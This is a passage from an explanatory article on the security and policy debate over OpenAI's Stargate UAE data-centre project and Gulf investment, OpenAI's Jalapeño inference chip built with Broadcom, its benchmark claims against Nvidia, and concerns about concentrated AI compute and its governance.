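The plan for the other four gigawatts will probably change. Four of Reuters' sources said the single ten-square-mile campus would probably become a network of data centres around the country. Officials were considering putting some of them underground, and the most sensitive ones inside mountains in the north. They were also adding missile interceptors and jamming equipment to the design. G42's statement that the project was progressing as planned, with its specifics under continuous review, does not contradict this account.

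A network of smaller sites can answer users' questions about as well as one campus, but it is less suited to training a single very large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and work best close together. If the UAE spreads the project out, its national AI service will be harder to knock out, but it may not have the giant training site that some American critics were most worried about.

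### Which risks American law covers

Gulf money in AI raises separate concerns about what a foreign shareholder might learn, what it might get the company to do, and what might happen to American chips in another country.

MGX owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so any confidential information it received from one would be valuable to at least two competitors, as well as to China. CFIUS, the committee that made Prosperity7 sell its shares in Rain, is responsible for reviewing both this risk and a shareholder's formal influence over a company. But it mostly lacks authority over small stakes that come without a board seat or access to technical data, and outsiders cannot tell whether it ever examined MGX's purchases.

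Informal influence is harder to regulate. A company that expects to ask the same fund for money next year has a reason to keep that fund happy now, whatever the terms of the shareholder agreement. In a memo to staff that leaked in July 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, argued that taking Gulf investment was acceptable, though he was not happy about it. He conceded that the hope of future investment would give the investors some soft power. MGX co-led Anthropic's funding round seven months later. OpenAI is more exposed to this influence because it has taken MGX's money in repeated rounds and will also run a data centre in the UAE.

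CFIUS has no authority over the data centre, because building one in Abu Dhabi is not a foreign investment in an American business. Export controls apply instead, and the Commerce Department can use a licence to set how many chips can be exported, who operates them and what the operator must report. After the chips arrive, Washington can block further shipments or cut off support, but it cannot easily get the chips back.

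### The case against the deals

G42's history with China is the critics' best-documented point. Besides the links to Huawei, Mike Gallagher alleged in his letter to Raimondo that G42 had ties to Chinese military companies and intelligence services. G42 denied the allegations but sold its Chinese investments, including a stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a security agreement that both governments supported, and G42 promised to remove Huawei equipment from its systems. In the 2025 campus deal, the UAE itself promised to cut its AI ties with China. Each promise was broader than the one before, which may show that American pressure works or that the earlier promises had left Washington unsatisfied. John Moolenaar, who succeeded Gallagher as chairman of the House committee on China, responded to the 2025 deals by asking for safeguards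 before any more agreements went ahead.

The critics also fear that chips sold to the UAE will end up serving China. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, answered that these chips come in racks eight feet tall that weigh two tons, so an inspector can visit the site and count them. Inspections are a good answer to smuggling, at least at a site with American operators, but they don't deal with a Chinese customer who rents time on the chips over the internet. Jimmy Goodrich had feared something close to this when he wrote about Gulf supercomputers for CSIS. The operator has to catch such rentals by checking who its customers are.

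Amodei raised the broadest objection in his memo. He opposed large training clusters in the Middle East because AI may become the most powerful technology, and an authoritarian government that hosts a large part of it could use it for military advantage or as leverage over democracies. He considered building the clusters there worse than selling such a government some shares. The distinction is reasonable, since a government can seize a data centre on its own territory but has few ways to take anything as a small shareholder.

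OpenAI's own statements make this objection awkward for the company. *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), published by OpenAI, contrasts democracies, where people build what users want, with authoritarian systems, where the leadership directs capital and orders construction. The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies, and its national security adviser controls both the fund that invests in OpenAI and the company that builds for it. By OpenAI's definition, the UAE is authoritarian, yet OpenAI presented Stargate UAE as the first of a series of partnerships "rooted in democratic values".

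The war made physical security a practical objection rather than a hypothetical one. Daniel Benaim, who handled the Arabian Peninsula at the State Department under President Biden, told Reuters the war was an "economic earthquake" for states that had promoted themselves as safe havens. He called hardening the infrastructure "vitally necessary". The extra protection will also cost money, and cheap, quick construction was part of the Gulf's appeal.

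### The case for them

OpenAI warns that America will lose the AI race if it cannot build power plants faster. China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, equal to a third of total US capacity. The Gulf has energy, land, and governments that can approve projects quickly. But China added as much capacity as the 5 GW campus in the UAE about every four days in 2024, so the campus does almost nothing to close the national gap. It is useful to OpenAI because it offers a lot of power in one country fairly soon. The UAE's supply is still limited, and at full capacity the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

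The argument that OpenAI needs Gulf capital is stronger for its data centres than for its shares, where MGX has been one of dozens of investors. Someone has to pay for the buildings and machines in a $30 billion cluster years before it earns revenue, and few private investors can wait as long as a state with oil income.

The deals' supporters in Washington mainly wanted to keep the region on American technology. "The nations that build and export AI infrastructure will shape standards," OpenAI wrote, warning that countries that bought Chinese systems would be locked into them. The Trump administration similarly argued that Huawei would supply the Gulf if American companies did not. The UAE's agreement to cut AI ties with China to get Nvidia's chips gives the argument some support. Washington keeps that leverage only while the UAE needs more chips and has no comparable supplier.

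### From Biden to Trump

Both administrations required licences for advanced chips bound for the UAE. Biden's officials approved sales slowly and case by case. In January 2025, days before leaving office, they issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have set worldwide limits. A country in the middle tier, such as the UAE, could have imported roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or twice that if its government signed a security agreement with Washington. American cloud companies with a security certification could have built more there, but could have put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one such country.

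Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule, calling it bureaucratic and a burden on innovation. The announcement came two days before companies had to comply and in the same week that the presidents unveiled the campus. Instead of setting general limits, the administration negotiated with each government separately and made investment in the United States one of the conditions. Biden's rule might have allowed the first stage of Stargate UAE if a certified American company ran it, but it almost certainly would not have allowed a 5 GW campus.

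So the change was largely in how much risk the United States would tolerate, especially in how much computing power it should allow in one Gulf state. Several safeguards survived in some form, including licences, American operators, reporting requirements and the demand that the UAE keep its distance from China. But the Trump administration dropped a real protection in the diffusion rule, which would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries, including the UAE. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model elsewhere, and a data centre has to hold the weights to serve ChatGPT to the Gulf. Without the licence requirement, the safety of the weights in Abu Dhabi depends on OpenAI's and Oracle's own security and on the terms of the chip licences, which the Commerce Department keeps confidential.

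## OpenAI's own chip with Broadcom, and the concern about concentrated compute

Nvidia makes most of the chips OpenAI uses, including those for Stargate UAE. Since 2023 OpenAI has also been working on its own accelerator, a chip built to speed up AI calculations. The first one, Jalapeño, handles only inference. OpenAI designed it for its own workloads and does not sell it.

### Why OpenAI wanted its own chip

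OpenAI wanted more capacity, lower costs and less dependence on Nvidia, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). The savings could be large because Nvidia's gross margin is above 70%, so a GPU that sells for $30,000 costs less than $9,000 to make. A company that designs its own chip still pays its partners a margin, but usually a smaller one.

The obstacle is the cost of the design. Reuters reported in February 2025 that one version of a large AI chip could cost $500 million to develop, and perhaps twice that with the software and other parts around it. Only a company that needs a huge number of chips can justify this. OpenAI expects to install 1.3 GW of Jalapeño in 2027. The chip has a power rating of 700 watts, and the rest of the rack might add another 60%, as it does in Nvidia's Blackwell racks. That makes about 1.1 kilowatts per chip, and

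1,300,000 kW ÷ 1.1 kW ≈ 1.2 million chips.

Even a $1 billion development bill comes to less than $900 a chip at that volume.

OpenAI decides what circuits the chip needs and how data moves between them. Broadcom, a large American chip company that also helps Google make its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), turns that design into a physical layout of transistors and wires. It also supplies the networking that lets thousands of chips work together. TSMC manufactures the chip on its 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, builds the boards and racks.

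### From a rumour to a 10 GW agreement

Reuters reported in October 2023 that OpenAI was considering making its own chips and had looked at a company it might buy. OpenAI instead hired Richard Ho, who had worked on Google's TPUs, and built a team. A year later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had set aside the idea of building factories because of the time and cost, and was designing a chip with Broadcom for TSMC to make. TSMC could accept this much more easily than Altman's request for 36 new factories, because the chip needed only a share of the capacity TSMC already had or planned.

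In September 2025 Broadcom said that a new customer, which newspapers wrongly identified as OpenAI, had ordered $10 billion of AI hardware. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in December that the buyer was Anthropic, which had ordered systems based on Google's TPUs.

The actual agreement with OpenAI came on 13 October 2025 and was much larger. OpenAI (2025) announced that Broadcom would install racks containing 10 GW of OpenAI's accelerators, starting in the second half of 2026 and finishing by the end of 2029. For the racks, the companies had signed only a term sheet, which sets out the main conditions of a deal and usually precedes a binding contract.

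The firm part of the plan is the 1.3 GW for 2027, which Broadcom called a contractual commitment on an earnings call, according to a transcript posted by VectorShift. Beyond that, SiliconANGLE reports that the company says it has "line of sight" to more than 5 GW, a sales term for orders it expects but may not have under contract. Unless many chips are installed in the last weeks of 2026, the partners would have to install about 8.7 GW in 2028 and 2029 to finish on time, nearly seven times the 2027 amount.

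Broadcom has brought in the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to help finance more than 20 GW of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026). The first $35 billion went to an Anthropic project. Broadcom's finance chief said the financing is meant to bridge the gap between the two labs' current cash flow and their upfront costs. So Broadcom is helping its customers borrow the money to buy its products, and its sales forecasts depend partly on lenders staying confident in OpenAI.

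### How Jalapeño works

A language model answers a question in two phases. It first processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic circuits busy. It then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip must reread the model's weights and stored data about the text so far, so it spends much of its time waiting for memory. A chip that is excellent at the first phase can therefore be slow at the second.

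OpenAI's engineers tried to make one chip good at both. They kept the stored data close to the circuits that use it, and connected the chips so that a whole request could stay inside one fast network. Rain also tried to reduce data movement, but Jalapeño does it with digital circuits and the newest generation of conventional high-speed memory.

OpenAI says the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out and believes this is a record for such an advanced chip. *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis by Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, counts about 16 months from the first hiring. Both figures can be right, because a team needs time to form and choose an approach before it starts the design. OpenAI's models sped up the work, for instance by improving the arithmetic circuits so that more of them fitted on the chip. The models also write software for the chip.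 On selected parts of one language model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code by human experts.

### How good it is

When OpenAI unveiled the chip on 24 June 2026, samples were already running one of the company's coding models in the lab at the intended speed and power. OpenAI claimed that the chip's performance per watt was "substantially better" than the best available, and promised a technical report. It published results two months later in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), and its engineers presented the design at Hot Chips, an industry conference.

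OpenAI compared Jalapeño with two of Nvidia's Blackwell systems, using three language models whose weights anyone can download. It reported maximum throughput per kilowatt of rated power. Multiplying those figures by each chip's power rating gives the throughput per chip, which is much less favorable to Jalapeño. On DeepSeek R1, for example, Jalapeño processed 19,641 tokens per second per kilowatt, compared with 11,781 for Nvidia's GB300. But the GB300 is rated at 1.4 kilowatts, twice Jalapeño's rating, so each GB300 processed about 16,500 tokens per second and each Jalapeño about 13,700.

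| Model | Nvidia system | Jalapeño's work per watt | Jalapeño's work per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times Nvidia's | 1.1 times Nvidia's |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times Nvidia's | 0.8 times Nvidia's |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times Nvidia's | 0.8 times Nvidia's |

OpenAI argues that work per watt is the more useful measure. That is right for companies that cannot get more electricity, including many data centre operators. A company that cannot get enough chips would care more about the last column.

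Jalapeño's advantage in speed is clearer. It completed requests 1.7 to 3.6 times faster, which is useful for AI agents that work through many steps in sequence. OpenAI also reports 104 times more throughput on DeepSeek R1, but that figure is a poor guide to ordinary use because it compares the two systems at the Nvidia system's fastest response speed, where a GPU serves very few users at once.

The closest thing to an outside check comes from SemiAnalysis, whose analysts watched the tests in OpenAI's lab and confirmed that the chip answered maths problems about as accurately as Nvidia's chips. Jalapeño was also ahead in their own comparison, even though the rival chips predicted several tokens at once and Jalapeño did not. But OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and the analysts had not seen results from their preferred test, which imitates long sessions with AI agents.

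They also thought Blackwell was the wrong chip to compare Jalapeño with. Nvidia was already shipping Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, which uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño and does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the older of the two Blackwell systems. Tan says Jalapeño is comparable to Rubin on OpenAI's workloads and runs leading models at half the cost of a GPU, but he has a financial interest in the chip. Jalapeño is quite likely more efficient than Blackwell at inference, but it is unclear whether it is more efficient than the chips Nvidia will be selling in 2027. If it only matched them at a much lower price, it would still be a success for OpenAI.

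### Deployment and the Samsung partnership

Tan said on 2 September 2026 that Broadcom had started shipping Jalapeño. A week earlier, OpenAI had still been qualifying the chip for production and planned to start using it in its data centres by the end of the year. The first shipments were therefore probably small, and neither company had said that ChatGPT was running on the chip. Tan also warned that memory shortages and late data centre construction may delay customers in installing their chips, so shipments are not a good measure of working capacity.

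OpenAI is already planning beyond TSMC. On 9 September, the head of its Korean office said it was doing "joint production and research" with Samsung on its next generation of chips, Reuters reported in *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation* (2026). He gave no details, and Samsung would not confirm anything. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* interpreted this as a sign that Samsung may manufacture processors alongside TSMC. A second manufacturer would help when TSMC cannot meet demand. But Samsung is also one of the biggest makers of memory, and in 2025 it signed a letter of intent to supply memory for Stargate, so the joint production could turn out to be mostly memory. Broadcom was preparing the second-generation chip for tape-out in September 2026, which suggests that if the processor itself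 moves to Samsung, it will be in a later generation.

### Why Jalapeño got further than Rain

OpenAI bought Rain's patents at about the time it was finishing Jalapeño, so the patents can hardly have shaped the chip's design. The two projects also had little in common, since Rain ended up designing for battery-powered devices and Jalapeño is for data centres. Rain had roughly $40 million, less than a tenth of what it can cost to develop one version of a large AI chip.

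The biggest difference between Rain's chip and Jalapeño was the buyer. Rain had to persuade outside customers to adopt an unfamiliar chip and write software for it, and OpenAI's letter of intent was not binding. OpenAI is Jalapeño's customer and writes the software itself. It knew which models the chip would have to run and could use every chip that worked. In late September 2026, OpenAI said that internal use would keep it busy for a long time, though it did not rule out offering the chip more widely (Roach, 2026, *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*).

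### Announced and working capacity

The Broadcom agreement, for 10 GW, was one of three large chip deals that OpenAI announced within a month, which together covered at least 26 GW. In September 2025 OpenAI signed a letter of intent with Nvidia for at least 10 GW of systems, and Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the capacity was installed. In early 2026 Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round instead. In October 2025 AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, agreed to supply 6 GW. AMD also gave OpenAI warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, which vest in stages as OpenAI buys the chips and AMD's share price rises.

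Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity had reached about 1.9 GW in 2025, up from 0.6 GW the year before. The three chip deals were for almost 14 times the 2025 figure. Adding them to Stargate's planned sites would count much of the same capacity twice, because the chips need data centres to house them.

OpenAI has also rented most of its compute, so it barely appears in ownership figures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share at about a quarter of all compute sold since 2022. These estimates rely on incomplete data on chip purchases, but ownership is plainly concentrated and probably becoming more so.

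The use of AI compute is less concentrated. Epoch AI finds that most of it does not go to the leading AI labs, since cloud companies rent chips to many customers and use others for their own services. But OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the world as a whole, and Epoch thinks the top labs could account for a much larger share within a few years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production.

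### Does a chip of its own give OpenAI too much power?

The worry is that one company could control the models, the chips and the data centres. OpenAI's own *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) explains how this could become self-reinforcing, although it presents the cycle as good news. Better chips make each answer cheaper, which attracts more customers, whose money pays for better models and more chips. Friar calls the result a "compounding advantage". A rival that buys its chips at Nvidia's prices would have to charge more or accept lower profits, and could fall further behind each year. If the cycle worked as well as Friar hopes, a few executives could decide how fast AI advances and who gets to use the best systems. Analysts quoted in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) raised a similar concern about the few companies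 that own most of the hardware.

OpenAI is still a long way from that position. Jalapeño is not designed for training, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia to build new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). It also needs Broadcom, TSMC, lenders and cloud companies, some of which compete with it. The concern is stronger as a prediction, because Tan expects both OpenAI and Anthropic to run their own data centres eventually, like Google and Microsoft, and says Broadcom is already helping them.

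Defenders of custom chips reply that the chips weaken Nvidia, which has had more power over the supply of AI compute than any lab. This is true, and OpenAI can benefit without replacing Nvidia, because a credible alternative helps it negotiate a better price. Friar says that a choice of suppliers maintains "pricing discipline". But the companies that can do this already buy chips by the hundred thousand. A university or a small startup cannot spend $500 million on a design, and OpenAI does not plan to sell them its Jalapeño chip.

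Google is the best test case because it has made its own chips for a decade. TPUs provide about three quarters of its compute, or nearly a fifth of the world's total. They have reduced Nvidia's market share and made Google the largest owner of AI compute. But Google also rents and sells TPUs to others, including Anthropic, one of its closest competitors, which is to get access to 5 GW of them from 2027. A custom chip can therefore increase competition between labs if its owner lets rivals use it, which OpenAI has not done.

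Custom chips also move some of Nvidia's power to other suppliers. Broadcom works on chips for Google, OpenAI and Meta, and TSMC manufactures chips for nearly every AI chip designer, including Nvidia. A lab that switches from Nvidia's chips to its own may still have to wait for manufacturing capacity at TSMC.

That queue also weakens the argument that new chips lower prices by adding to supply. While TSMC is short of capacity, a wafer it uses for Jalapeño is one it cannot use for Nvidia. OpenAI's chip adds to the world's useful compute mainly by doing more work with the same electricity. Samsung would add to supply if it made some of the processors in factories that would otherwise stand idle. Prices may still fall, but Friar, like Altman, expects use to grow as AI gets cheaper. If it does, OpenAI would keep buying every chip it could get.

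### Is concentrated compute easier to regulate?

Some researchers see an advantage in the concentration. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest ingredient of AI for governments to control. Data and algorithms can be copied easily, but training an advanced model takes thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. Governments can count the chips and block access to them. Very few companies can make them, so a regulator has only a few places to watch. It could, for example, keep a register of advanced chips or require cloud companies to report very large training runs.

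Several OpenAI employees co-wrote the paper. It warns that control over compute could concentrate power in governments as well as companies, and that regulators could misuse that control.

Their argument depends mostly on concentration among chip manufacturers rather than AI labs, since regulators can watch TSMC whether it makes chips for three labs or thirty. Custom chips make little difference to this oversight as long as they come from the same few factories, and adding Samsung would give regulators only one more company to watch. A single dominant lab would be simpler to inspect than thirty but harder to punish, especially if the government relied on its models. Chips like Jalapeño expose a gap in rules that cover only training, because a lab with a million inference chips could run an enormous number of AI agents without starting a training run that it had to report.
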